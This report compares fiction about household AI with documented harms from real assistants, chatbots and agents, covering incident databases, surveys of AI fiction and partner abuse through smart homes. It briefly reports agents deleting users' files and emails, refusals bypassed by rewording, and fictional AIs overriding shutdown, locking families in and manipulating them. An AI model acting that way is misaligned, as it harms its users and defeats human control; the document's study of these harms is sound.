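# Fiction about household AI compared with the documented harms of real assistants and chatbots

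## What counts as fiction about household AI, and how can it be checked against real events?

Fiction about household AI includes stories, novels, films and television in which an artificial intelligence serves a person or a family at home. It is older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in single rooms where one vast machine brings them food and music and lets them talk to each other. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, and in *M3GAN* (2022), a robot doll kills to protect the girl in its care. Since the 2010s, people have had real AI products in their homes, and courts, regulators and researchers have documented harm from some of them, so the stories can now be compared with real events.

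This report compares the fiction with real consumer AI, meaning the voice assistants, chatbots, companion apps, AI toys and personal agents that people use at home or in private life. Whether a product counts depends on how it is used rather than on its technology, so the same chatbot is included when a teenager talks to it at home but not when a law firm uses it to draft a contract.

A story counts as fiction about household AI if the machine's job is to serve a household. This includes stories about a robot nanny or a house that locks its own doors. It excludes the war machines of *The Terminator* and HAL 9000, the ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although these are often the first examples people think of. They may offer lessons about AI in general, but a story without a customer, a family or a product leaves out most of what could go wrong with household AI.

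### How the products work

A smart speaker does little by itself. Its microphone runs all the time, and a small program on the device compares the last moments of sound with the pattern of the wake word. When the match is close enough, the speaker starts sending audio to the company's servers. Software there turns the speech into text, sorts the text into one of a list of known requests (play a song, set a timer), carries out the request and sends back a spoken reply. Newer speakers pass the text to a language model instead of sorting it into a list. Because the match only has to be close, a word on television that sounds like the wake word can start a recording that nobody asked for.

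A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. During training, the program predicts each next word fragment in an enormous body of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers after each prediction to make the correct fragment more likely. To answer a question, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, adds a likely one to the text and repeats. None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true, so the model can present a false statement as fact, which is called a hallucination.

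After this stage, a model might continue a question with three more questions, so the company tunes it. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the company adjusts the model until its answers score well. Refusals of dangerous requests come largely from similar tuning. The model is therefore very likely to refuse such requests, but rewording one can sometimes get it to comply. A companion chatbot, one designed or used for a continuing personal relationship as friend, partner or confidant, usually adds a fixed persona and stored notes from earlier conversations.

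An agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or buying things. It is typically a language model run in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes the next step in a set format. Ordinary software then performs that step, such as opening the inbox or pressing a button, and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished. An error in an agent's text can therefore delete a file or make a payment, whereas a chatbot's error can have such effects only if someone acts on it.

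### The record of real harm

Real cases can be looked up in an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by its editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment with an AI system implicated. Because the harm is only alleged, an entry does not establish that it happened. One incident can also have many news reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. By September the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident number 1697, though a running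 number is not an exact total.

Other collections use different rules and have different totals. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor, which is built from news articles, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards (a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm), roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's highest number. Both rely on the press, so most of the gap presumably comes from what each one counts. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) drew on a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which then held more than 1,500 incidents and issues.

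Many of the database's entries concern robotaxis, police licence-plate readers or invented citations in legal briefs, so anyone studying household AI has to pick out the relevant ones. The database's labels help only partly because, as Krawczyk and colleagues found, contributors fill in the classification fields inconsistently. A research group at MIT now uses language models to sort the reports because, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), there are too many for people to review.

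The totals don't measure how much harm AI does. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, described reports of incidents rising by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, with the first ten months of 2025 already ahead of all of 2024. More harm would produce that curve, but so would more users, more journalists covering the subject or more hours of editing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, acknowledges the effect of editing. The database gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that exists partly because Atherton became curious about Kosovo's local press and worked backwards through it. Entries can also be dated years after the events they describe. One from September 2026 concerns a Kansas police officer whose arrest made the local news in 2022.

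The gaps in the databases matter more for household AI than for most subjects. An entry needs an event, and preferably a date, a victim and an article. Suppose a widower spends two years talking to a companion chatbot and gradually stops seeing friends. The harm has no date, no reporter hears of it, and the man himself may not think of it as harm. Paeth and colleagues note more generally that some harms have no clear start or end, some repeat in near-identical form across huge numbers of users, and some show up only in the aggregate. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would affect 10,000 people among a billion users, and perhaps none of their cases would make the news. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that its severity scale, which rates single incidents, leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events.

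Court filings can reveal chat logs that no journalist could obtain. But a complaint is one side's account, many suits settle before a judge or jury finds any facts, and lawsuits cover only people who have a lawyer and a legally recognised injury. Regulators can compel documents and issue findings, but they work slowly and address only the questions their statutes cover, so a ruling about deceptive advertising won't establish whether a product makes its users lonely.

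Company figures can cover all of a company's conversations, which no outside source can do, but the company decides what to count and whether to publish. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that without laws or reporting standards, developers have little incentive to acknowledge harm, since doing so exposes them to legal and commercial trouble. The public often fails to report harm too, they add. Controlled studies are the best evidence on cause, because researchers assign people at random to use a product or not. But these studies tend to be short, rely on volunteers and, for ethical reasons, stay well away from severe harm. A slow harm that embarrasses its victim, and that no company measures, could go unrecorded in all of these sources.

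### Four grades

A story about household AI can be checked against documented events by comparing their failure modes. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system causes harm, described by what goes wrong and why. The comparison has four possible results.

| Grade | In fiction | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cause match | A story shows the harm | The same harm, arising in much the same way |
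| Outcome match | A story shows the harm | The same harm, from a different cause |
| Unfulfilled plot | The plot is common | No documented case with consumer AI so far |
| Missed harm | Stories rarely or never told it beforehand | The harm is documented |

Because the record misses so much, a plot that has not come true "so far" may be impossible, may not have happened yet, or may already be happening in someone's home without being reported.

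The distinction between cause and outcome matters in practice because someone who correctly expects a harm but mistakes its cause will guard against the wrong thing.

### A worked example

In *A Logic Named Joe*, Leinster (1946) imagines a home terminal called a logic. It has a screen and keys, and it connects to "the tank", a building full of recorded facts that is linked to other tanks around the country. People use their logics for phone calls, weather forecasts, bookkeeping, children's homework and romantic advice. Censor circuits block improper questions. Then an assembly-line flaw too small for the gauges to detect makes one logic different from the rest. The narrator, a repairman, names it Joe.

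Joe causes harm while trying to be useful, unlike the machine in a rogue-AI plot, which forms its own aims and turns on the people it serves. The narrator insists that Joe "ain't vicious" and only wants to work right. From a family's living room, Joe rearranges the tank so that every logic offers to solve any problem, and disables the censor circuits because they get in the way of good service. A repairman jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and is given a method of murder. A boy learns to counterfeit money. There are fifty-four more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours.

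The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 is a real event to compare with the fiction. It is established that the accused gunman had used ChatGPT and that prosecutors have read the logs. Court filings show more than 200 AI messages entered into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The claim that ChatGPT's answers helped with the attack is an allegation. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, he gave his opinion that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

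An OpenAI spokeswoman told the press that the company bore no responsibility for the Florida State University shooting and had voluntarily shared information with the police, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a civil suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of a man who died in the shooting replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes.

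Grading starts with the harm. In Leinster's story, a general question-answering machine, open to anyone, gives a user practical help with violence. The allegation in the Florida case is the same. If it is true, the pair is at least an outcome match. If it is false, the pair gets no grade, and Leinster's plot must be compared with another real case. One candidate is a Swiss indictment, reported in the AI Incident Database, that describes a man using ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small boys in Zurich. But using ChatGPT to plan an attack does not establish that it gave a harmful answer.

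The story and the Florida case differ in cause. Joe is the product of an accident that has happened once, while the Florida accusation concerns the ordinary product in working order. The accusation doesn't depend on a program having decided to switch the safeguards off. ChatGPT's trained refusals depend on the model recognizing danger from the wording, and a user can make a series of requests that each look harmless. ChatGPT can also give wrong answers, whereas Joe's are always right because logics in Leinster's world can't make mistakes.

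The story's grade is therefore outcome match. "Much the same way" has to exclude something, and one good test is whether the story's remedy would work in the real case. Leinster's repairman stops the trouble by carrying one machine down to the cellar, but the Florida case has no such machine to unplug. A more generous grader could reasonably object that Leinster got the central point right, since his narrator remarks that working out a poisoning differs only in degree from working out a cube root. That is a fair description of a system built to help whoever is asking.

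One story can receive several grades, because each failure mode in it needs its own comparison. Joe also starts a service that gives a person's debts, arrests and marital history to anyone who types that person's name, which is a privacy failure. The engineers find that they can't shut the tank down because business, broadcasting and the telephone all run on it, which is a failure of dependence.

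### Two traps

"A Logic Named Joe" is famous today because it resembles the present, which is a problem because people usually find such matches by searching a very large number of stories when they already know the outcome. In *A Logic Named Joe*, a review of the story, Franson (2001) recalls having read several times that science fiction had failed to predict the personal computer before a friend remembered Leinster's story.

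There are so many stories about thinking machines that a few will match later events by luck. Suppose there are 5,000 stories, and each has a one in a thousand chance of matching some later event by accident. (Both numbers are invented.) The expected number of lucky matches is 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Loose descriptions produce more lucky matches, because "a computer gives bad advice" fits far more stories than "a home terminal's safeguards fail and it helps a user plan a crime".

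The way to avoid cherry-picking is to choose the stories before looking for matches, grade every plot in them and count the failures. Leinster's story has plenty of failures, since Joe also delivers a working perpetual-motion machine, the transmutation of metals and a device that seems to dodge through extra dimensions. As a single hand-picked hit, the story is useful for showing how grading works, but not for estimating how often fiction gets things right.

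The other mistake is to treat a story as evidence. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 define this fallacy as drawing conclusions about the world from statements invented for a story, and they trace the phrase to a 2003 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) considers the natural defence that nobody believes *The Matrix* is true, and that novelists have already done some useful thinking about the future that we could borrow.

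A good plot and a good forecast have different requirements. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example that sudden human extinction may be more likely than a heroic victory over robot invaders, but would make a dull film. A novelist also can't write "I don't know". The plot has to follow one course of events, down to the colour of the earrings, and every added detail makes the whole less probable. Yudkowsky measures this in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might be a 100-bit proposition, one among roughly 2^100 alternatives. It would take about 98 bits of evidence even to make it worth discussing, and the film provides none.

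Yudkowsky argues that people who bring up *The Terminator* in conversation treat it like a historical precedent, as if the war had happened on another planet, rather than as a prophecy. His essay rests on argument and anecdote, and experiments would have to test whether films really shift beliefs this way. Whatever they find, a story can suggest a failure worth looking for, but the evidence has to come from the record. Yudkowsky worries most that people will rely on remembered fiction instead of looking at all. An investigator who begins with killer dolls, for example, may never ask about harms that don't appear in fiction.

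## Which failures do these stories tell about most often?

In the best-known early stories about household AI, the danger was usually a machine that did its job so thoroughly that people could no longer manage without it or make it stop. Stories about killer dolls came later. The works below are a selection, some famous and others notable for a plot that was rare at the time.

| Year | Work | What happens |
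|---|---|---|
| 1909 | E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops" | People who rely on one machine for everything die when it breaks down |
| 1946 | Murray Leinster, "A Logic Named Joe" | A home terminal answers dangerous questions |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | Robots built to protect people forbid them almost everything |
| 1950 | Ray Bradbury, "The Veldt" | Children turn an automated nursery against their parents |
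| 1951 | Isaac Asimov, "Satisfaction Guaranteed" | A lonely wife falls for the robot butler she is testing |
| 1970 | Shinichi Hoshi, *Voice Net* | An AI in the telephone network of apartment buildings steers the residents |
| 1972 | Ira Levin, *The Stepford Wives* | Husbands replace their wives with obedient robots |
| 1977 | *Demon Seed* (film) | A computer takes over an automated house and imprisons the woman who lives there |
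| 1984 | *Electric Dreams* (film) | A home computer becomes its owner's rival in love |
| 1999 | *Smart House* (television film) | A house that has learned to act like a mother locks the family in |
| 2012 | *Robot & Frank* (film) | A retired burglar gets his care robot to help him steal |
| 2013 | *Her* (film) | A man falls in love with his operating system, which eventually leaves him |
| 2013 | *Black Mirror*, "Be Right Back" (television) | A grieving woman buys a copy of her partner, built from his messages |
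| 2019 | *Child's Play* (film) | A connected doll without its safeguards kills to keep its owner |
| 2021 | Kazuo Ishiguro, *Klara and the Sun* | A mother considers replacing her sick daughter with a robot companion |
| 2022 | *M3GAN* (film) | A robot doll kills to protect the girl in its care |
| 2023 | *T.I.M.* (film) | A robot manservant becomes obsessed with its owner |
| 2024 | *AfrAId* (film) | A digital assistant wins over a family and takes charge |
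| 2025 | *Cassandra* (television) | A smart home's assistant tries to take the mother's place |
| 2025 | *Companion* (film) | A man tampers with his robot girlfriend in order to have someone killed |
| 2025 | Silvia Park, *Luminous* | A family's missing robot son turns up in a scrapyard |
| 2026 | *Toy Story 5* (film) | A tablet competes with the toys for a child's attention |

Stories from 1947 to 2025 show machines taking control of people's lives at home, usually in the name of looking after them. Stories about attachment to a machine are nearly as old. Asimov's story about a lonely wife appeared 62 years before *Her*, which is about a lonely man. In stories from 1950, 1972, 2012 and 2025, people misuse an obedient machine. Jealousy appears in a 1984 story about a home computer and again in *T.I.M.*, in which, according to Verdict, a couple's new robot becomes infatuated with the woman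 and finally turns violent.

Companies become more prominent in the 2010s. "Be Right Back" is partly about a paid service with upgrades, and *M3GAN* is about a toy company in a hurry. Douglas Adams was already mocking appliances with cheerful personalities created for marketing in 1978. According to The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, fear of AI never goes away in film, but films in recent decades have questioned it more and shown gentler machines, such as the rubbish collector in *WALL-E*.

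A hand-picked list like this can show that a plot existed by a certain year, but measuring how common it was requires counting how often it appears in a fixed sample.

### Which warnings reach the screen

The designer Chris Noessel wrote *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, to find out which stories about AI people should be telling but aren't. The series grew out of a workshop in Norway.

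The sample came from the workshop, a Wikipedia list, and titles tagged with AI on the film database IMDb. The list on Sci-fi Interfaces has 119 entries, from *Metropolis* to *Blade Runner 2049*. For each one, Noessel noted the "takeaways", or what a viewer could reasonably conclude from it about real AI. Each story was one entry, so a film with one good AI and one evil AI got a single line.

Noessel then collected manifestos from groups concerned with AI and condensed their recommendations into one list. Each takeaway was linked to every recommendation it touched on. For example, "AI will seek to subjugate us" was linked to two recommendations, that an AI must not do what people don't want and that its goals must match theirs. Recommendations with no links represented stories that nobody was telling.

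Of the 49 recommendations, 22 appeared on screen. They include being able to correct or unplug an AI, having privacy laws, preventing AI from using economic persuasion on people, and reining in "ultracapitalist" AI. These recommendations resemble the plots about control, surveillance and corporate greed in fiction about household AI.

Several of the principles missing from these stories matter a great deal for a product in someone's living room. An AI should be secure against outsiders, be reliable, and state how confident it is. (Noessel's example on Sci-fi Interfaces is an AI that recommends going back to school for a doctorate when it is only 16% certain.) It should also be accountable, so that anyone subject to its decision can object and ask for a human to review it. The stories also leave out liability law. Hallucinations are a failure of both reliability and stated confidence, since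 they usually come in the same assured tone as everything else.

Conversely, twelve takeaways from the screen matched nothing in the manifestos, including that AI is evil and that AI will want to become human. Noessel reports on Sci-fi Interfaces that the tenth most common takeaway in the whole survey was that a machine will spontaneously develop feelings or sentience. In *Electric Dreams*, this happens after champagne spills on a computer's keyboard.

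The figure of 27 depends on one person's judgment. Noessel did the condensing himself, and writes on Sci-fi Interfaces that it was "just me and my interpretive skills". A second reader might well have filled some of the gaps. Noessel holds that all the AI on screen is reliable, but HAL 9000 wrongly predicts the failure of a working antenna part before it kills anyone. *WarGames*, also in the sample, depends on a teenager getting into a military computer from his bedroom, which is surely a story about security. The 27 are therefore better understood as recommendations to which screen fiction gives little attention than as subjects it has never touched.

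The method also misses any harm that neither the screenwriters nor the experts had thought of. The manifestos predate ChatGPT, and none of the 49 recommendations concerns a chatbot that flatters its user.

### Hopes, fears and kinds of machine

For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) used a larger and looser body of material, 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

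| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: that power turns on them |

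Control connects each hope with its fear, so the same machine can look wonderful or terrible depending on who is in charge of it. Household fiction mostly belongs to the two middle pairs. "With Folded Hands" begins with ease, as robots do the chores, and ends with people who have no purpose. *Her* moves from gratification towards alienation.

This scheme sorts plots but does not rank them by frequency. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, gives a rough idea of which ones circulate most. In its survey of 1,078 people in the UK, 44% had come across the uprising narrative in the media or in conversation, and only 20% had come across the alienation narrative.

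In all eight categories, AI is good at what it does, even when it rebels. None has an obvious place for a mediocre assistant that sounds sure of itself, which fits Noessel's finding about reliability. The agreement between the two studies would be stronger evidence if they drew on different cultures, but Cave and colleagues describe the eight narratives as Anglophone and Western, and most of Noessel's titles come from Hollywood.

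*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs, each from a different work. Of these works, 55 are from Japan and 52 are from the United States. Seven specialists from the Japanese association of science fiction writers helped set the criteria. A keyword search would have missed many older stories, which were written before anyone used the term "AI".

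The team recorded 20 facts about each AI, such as its task, its energy source and how human it looked. They scored some of these on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped AI, for instance, scored 0.25 for human shape. Two experts did the scoring and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). A clustering program then put each AI in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups until four remained.

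- Human-type AIs talk, have bodies and look like people. There were 46, or 40% of the total, and housework was their most common task.
- Buddy-type AIs are conscious tools or vehicles that work alongside a person. There were 26, including HAL.
- Infrastructure-type AIs run through networks and manage facilities. There were 25, and all of them date from 1970 or later.
- Machine-type AIs are simple and inflexible, with jobs that range from babysitting to warfare. There were 18.

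The standard household AI in this sample is a servant who looks like a person. Human-type AIs had the highest average friendliness towards people of the four groups, at 0.84, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Machine-type AIs do harm mostly by being too rigid, and the buddies sometimes go out of control because human orders put them in a dilemma. Neither is quite a rogue-AI plot, because the machine hasn't formed aims of its own.

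Human-type AIs fell from 43% of the works of 1946–1995 (32 of 74) to 24% of those of 1996–2019 (7 of 29), while infrastructure rose from 19% (14 works) to 38% (11 works). Elsewhere the paper divides the works between the periods slightly differently. Fiction may have been moving towards the networked services that people now have at home, but 29 works is a small sample.

A bigger obstacle to using this study as a count is that, when several AIs resembled each other, Osawa and colleagues kept the original and left out the imitations. That rule makes sense for mapping the range of what writers have imagined, but it is very poorly suited to measuring how often a plot recurs, because it removes the repetition.

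### Newer counts

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) made the most systematic recent attempt to classify these stories, in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*. They found 113 films about robots and AI on IMDb and ran 565 pages of plot synopses through a program that groups words that tend to occur together. The program produced six groups, the largest of which, with 27% of the classified text, they named "antagonist". Its typical words include "shoot", "gun", "truck" and "door". The next largest were "support" (22%), made up largely of *Star Wars*, and "relationship" (17%), which covers the complicated dealings between people and the beings they create.

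An AI that fights people is therefore the biggest theme, and none of the six groups is about the home. The percentages are shares of synopsis text rather than of films, so a synopsis that describes every chase adds more to the total than one with a single line about a man who stopped seeing his friends. The *Terminator* films also contribute heavily to the antagonist group.

For *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023), students at SWPS University in Warsaw watched and coded 51 films and 22 series instead of counting words, and their most frequent theme was different. It was the humanisation of machines, either by giving them bodies or by attributing emotions to them, and it was recorded about twice as often as any other theme. The films and series were all Western and mostly taken from box-office and popularity rankings. More than a dozen students shared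 the work and discussed the codes in weekly workshops. They did not try to build a representative sample, and their themes, such as "trust – distrust", are broader than failure modes.

Two publications from February 2026 don't count these failures either. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, looks for patterns in nine films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each, and connects the live-action dystopian classics with pessimism about technology. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI relationships in fiction* (2026) describes a study of how fiction portrays coexistence with AI as a relationship, which is closer to household life.

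None of these counts covers household fiction alone. Only about eight of Noessel's 119 titles have a machine whose main job is to serve a household or keep someone company: *A.I.*, *Bicentennial Man*, *Demon Seed*, *Electric Dreams*, *Her*, *Robot & Frank* and two episodes of *Black Mirror*. The machine turns on the people it lives with in just two of them, *Demon Seed* and *Electric Dreams*. The others are mostly about love, grief or a machine that suffers. Eight titles are too few to settle the question, and the list ends before the run of horror films that began with *Child's Play*. Still, they suggest that rebellion may be less common in household stories than in AI fiction as a whole.

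### Why writers keep choosing these plots

Part of the explanation is what works on film. Noessel points out that building things is slow and repetitive, with many false starts, so design rarely gets more than a montage. A story about monitoring has to explain both the AI and the monitor, which takes a lot of exposition, and if the safeguard works, there is little to tell. On Sci-fi Interfaces, Noessel also describes a commercial loop in which viewers who know little about AI accept silly causes, and producers pay for whatever viewers accept.

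This explains some of the gaps better than others. Accountability should work very well on screen, since courtroom drama is among television's most dependable formulas, and Noessel concedes that it should be easy to write AI into a courtroom drama. Perhaps writers hadn't come across the issue, since the right to have a human review an automated decision wasn't a popular topic in 2018.

Written fiction has a bias similar to film's. Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* surveyed short stories from roughly the past decade and found them still focused on twentieth-century questions: whether a machine can feel, whether people can love it, and whether it will revolt. Few dealt with machine learning, the statistical technique behind nearly all current AI. The survey is a critic's reading without a fixed sample or a tally, but it names dozens of stories that anyone can check.

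Walton's explanation is that many harms from AI have no good human equivalent. A rebellious servant is easy to imagine because there have been rebellious servants, but there is no comparable character for a system that gradually erodes the privacy of millions of people. A writer who needs a character therefore gives the machine a mind, and the original problem tends to disappear from the story. In *Klara and the Sun*, for example, a scientist wants to open up the "black box" of the robot's brain. Real machine-learning models are opaque because nobody can translate their billions of numbers into reasons, whereas Klara narrates the novel and explains herself throughout.

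Even writers who try not to give machines feelings find it hard to avoid. Peter Watts insists in "Malak" (2010) that his military drone has no feelings or self-awareness, but Walton finds that he still describes it with words such as "hesitated" and "uncertain".

Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) met the same difficulty when studying AI policy in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* They interviewed technologists, writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent stories to draw up a preliminary taxonomy. Their main finding is that AI remains deeply ambiguous in both policy and culture. People struggle to say where machine intelligence begins and ends and how much agency it has, so they find it hard to govern. Killer-robot stories lack this ambiguity, because everyone can see what the robot is and what it is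 trying to do. In response, the project commissioned six new stories about intelligence and justice, which Slate published in 2019 and 2020 with essays in reply.

Some writers had already found ways around the problem. Walton describes a strand of short fiction about gig work, scoring and surveillance that seldom mentions AI, referring instead to "the algorithm" or "the platform". Cory Doctorow's "Affordances" (2019) and Naomi Kritzer's "Better Living Through Algorithms" (2023) belong to it. A search for "robots" and "artificial intelligence", like the one Peiro and colleagues used for films, could miss these stories, so some plots that seem absent from fiction may be absent only from the samples. The chatbot in S. L. Huang's "Murder by Pixel" (2022) is even closer to a current product. It hounds people online and does all its damage by writing to them. Walton notes that even this story ends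 up calling the chatbot a demon.

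## Have household assistants taken control of the people they serve?

In fiction, household machines take control of the people they serve. Some lock people in to keep them safe, some want a person for themselves, and some secretly rearrange a family's life. No real assistant is known to have done any of this for aims of its own. Abusive partners, however, have used smart homes to control people, and in 2026 several AI agents deleted files and emails that their users wanted to keep.

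### How the machines in the stories take over

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" is the best-known story in which protection becomes imprisonment. Underhill, who sells simple robots in a small town, discovers a new rival selling much better ones. These humanoids work for nothing and follow one Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Almost everything people enjoy carries some risk, so the humanoids stop people from doing it. People who resist undergo brain surgery and are happy afterwards.

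The humanoids have no grudge against anyone. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after one of his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he made sure that nobody could turn them to bad purposes. In the story, they take control because their kindly instruction has no limits and because the protection against misuse also prevents anyone, including Sledge, from correcting them. Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the feeling behind the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long.

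In *Smart House*, the takeover has a more modern cause. Thirteen-year-old Ben wants to stop his widowed father from remarrying, so he shows 1950s television to PAT, the program that runs their house, to teach it to be a mother. When his father later tells PAT to be more responsible with the children, PAT looks for more examples of strict parenting and becomes unbearable. This part of the story is a fair sketch of how a machine learning system can copy its examples and take a vague instruction too far. The script then gives PAT hurt feelings, and it overrides a shutdown, throws out the father's girlfriend and locks the family in because it thinks the world outside is dangerous. Ben ends the lockdown by persuading PAT that it can never be a real mother.

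In Jean-Pierre Jeunet's *Bigbug* (2022), household robots lock a group of suburbanites indoors and explain only that leaving is unsafe. They are right, because other robots are staging an uprising outside. One of the prisoners reasons that the house will have to open the doors if staying becomes more dangerous than leaving, so he arranges a fire. The doors open, and one of the hostile robots is waiting on the doorstep. The problem is that the people inside can't see the house's reasons or overrule it.

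In stories about possession, by contrast, the machine takes control because it wants something for itself. In *Demon Seed*, a research computer called Proteus asks its developer, Alex Harris, for a terminal from which to study human beings. Harris refuses, but Proteus finds an unused terminal in Harris's own home, which he has filled with voice-controlled devices. Proteus wants Harris's estranged wife, Susan, to bear its child, so it uses the terminal to lock the doors, close the shutters and cut off communication while she is inside. The plot depends on both the machine's desires and a connection that someone forgot to close.

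In *Subservience* (2024), a construction foreman buys a robot servant, Alice, to help at home while his wife is in hospital. He resets the robot so that it can watch *Casablanca* as if for the first time. Alice then becomes attached to him, kills a man who threatens him and tries to get rid of his wife. The doll in *M3GAN* has a similar attachment to a child.

In *AfrAId*, a digital assistant called AIA manipulates a family, though at first it helps them a great deal. It organises their routines, identifies a son's heart condition and removes a fake sex video of the daughter from the internet. When the parents switch it off, they struggle to cope, and the daughter switches it back on. Meanwhile, AIA's company has bought the father's workplace and promoted him, and AIA has forged a video apology from the daughter's boyfriend and crashed his car. It also convinces another couple that the family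 has kidnapped their child, and the couple turn up with guns. AIA turns out to be self-aware and to have frightened its own staff into obeying it.

Most of AIA's method would work without self-awareness. A product could become hard to give up simply by being helpful, much as users can become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots. But forging messages and buying an employer, as happens in the film, require a long plan aimed at one family.

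### Who has used smart homes to control people?

Research on smart homes and reporting on agents contain no case of an assistant confining or coercing its owner for its own ends, though a thorough search of the incident databases could still find one. Older smart speakers are unlikely to have done this, since they only carry out requests from a fixed list.

Evidence of people using household devices to control others goes back to at least the late 2010s. SBS's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* reported that callers to domestic violence help lines were increasingly describing a loss of control over internet-connected doors, thermostats, lights and speakers. Nobody appeared to be counting the cases at the time.

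*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account. Between June 2022 and April 2023, the researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States about partner abuse involving connected devices. Three were survivors, and 17 were advocates, such as case managers and lawyers, who had helped survivors. For each incident a participant could remember, the interviewers asked which devices the abuser used, how the survivor found out and what the survivor tried to do about it. The participants described 39 instances, each a combination of one survivor, one device and one type of abuse.

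Spying was much more common than locking people in or out of their homes. Fourteen participants described hidden tracking devices, and 13 described hidden cameras. Seven, by the study's count, described harassment through the home, in which abusers flickered the lights, changed the temperature or talked through a speaker. In one case the lights kept a survivor awake and the changing temperature raised the energy bill. Only two described abusers who cut off access to something. One abuser changed the code on a shared smart lock and shut the survivor out of the home.

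These numbers can't show how common the abuse is. The sample is small, most participants were white women in the Midwest, and the advocates were describing other people's experiences. Survivors often can't prove what happened, so the study may miss cases that nobody could identify. It does show in some detail how an abuser can use a home to control someone.

Ownership and access explain a lot of it. Stephenson and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that the person who installs a smart device tends to have the most control over it. One survivor discovered in a video doorbell's settings that her partner's phone had access, although he had denied it. Another abuser put cameras around a house and said they were there to protect the family. The machines in "With Folded Hands" and *Smart House* make the same claim about what they do. *Demon Seed* comes close to the real pattern, since the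 husband automates the house where his estranged wife has to live, but it doesn't make much of this.

Household devices often don't need to malfunction to cause harm. *Abuse Vectors* identified 32 smart devices in web accounts of abuse by partners, relatives, housemates and others. It sorted the abuse into covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing and intended use. The last category covers abuse through features that work as their makers intended. Controlling a thermostat by phone from another city is convenient for some households, but an abuser can use the same feature against the people at home.

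The harm in *Smart House*, a home that shuts someone out or makes life there miserable, therefore has real counterparts with a different cause. This makes it an outcome match, although a lock with a changed code involves no AI. In at least one case, an abuser used a smart speaker to learn when the survivor would be at a grocery store and then confronted the survivor there. A machine imprisoning its owner because it wants to has so far happened only in fiction.

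The fictional remedies would be useless to these survivors. They have no machine to argue with, as Ben does with PAT, and getting rid of the device may not help. Thermostats and similar products typically keep no record of who changed a setting. A survivor who lives with the abuser may find it almost impossible to stop the abuse, and trying can provoke more of it. An advocate quoted by Stephenson and colleagues said that clients were often dealing with work, their own safety and the end of a relationship while being asked to learn how to set up a router.

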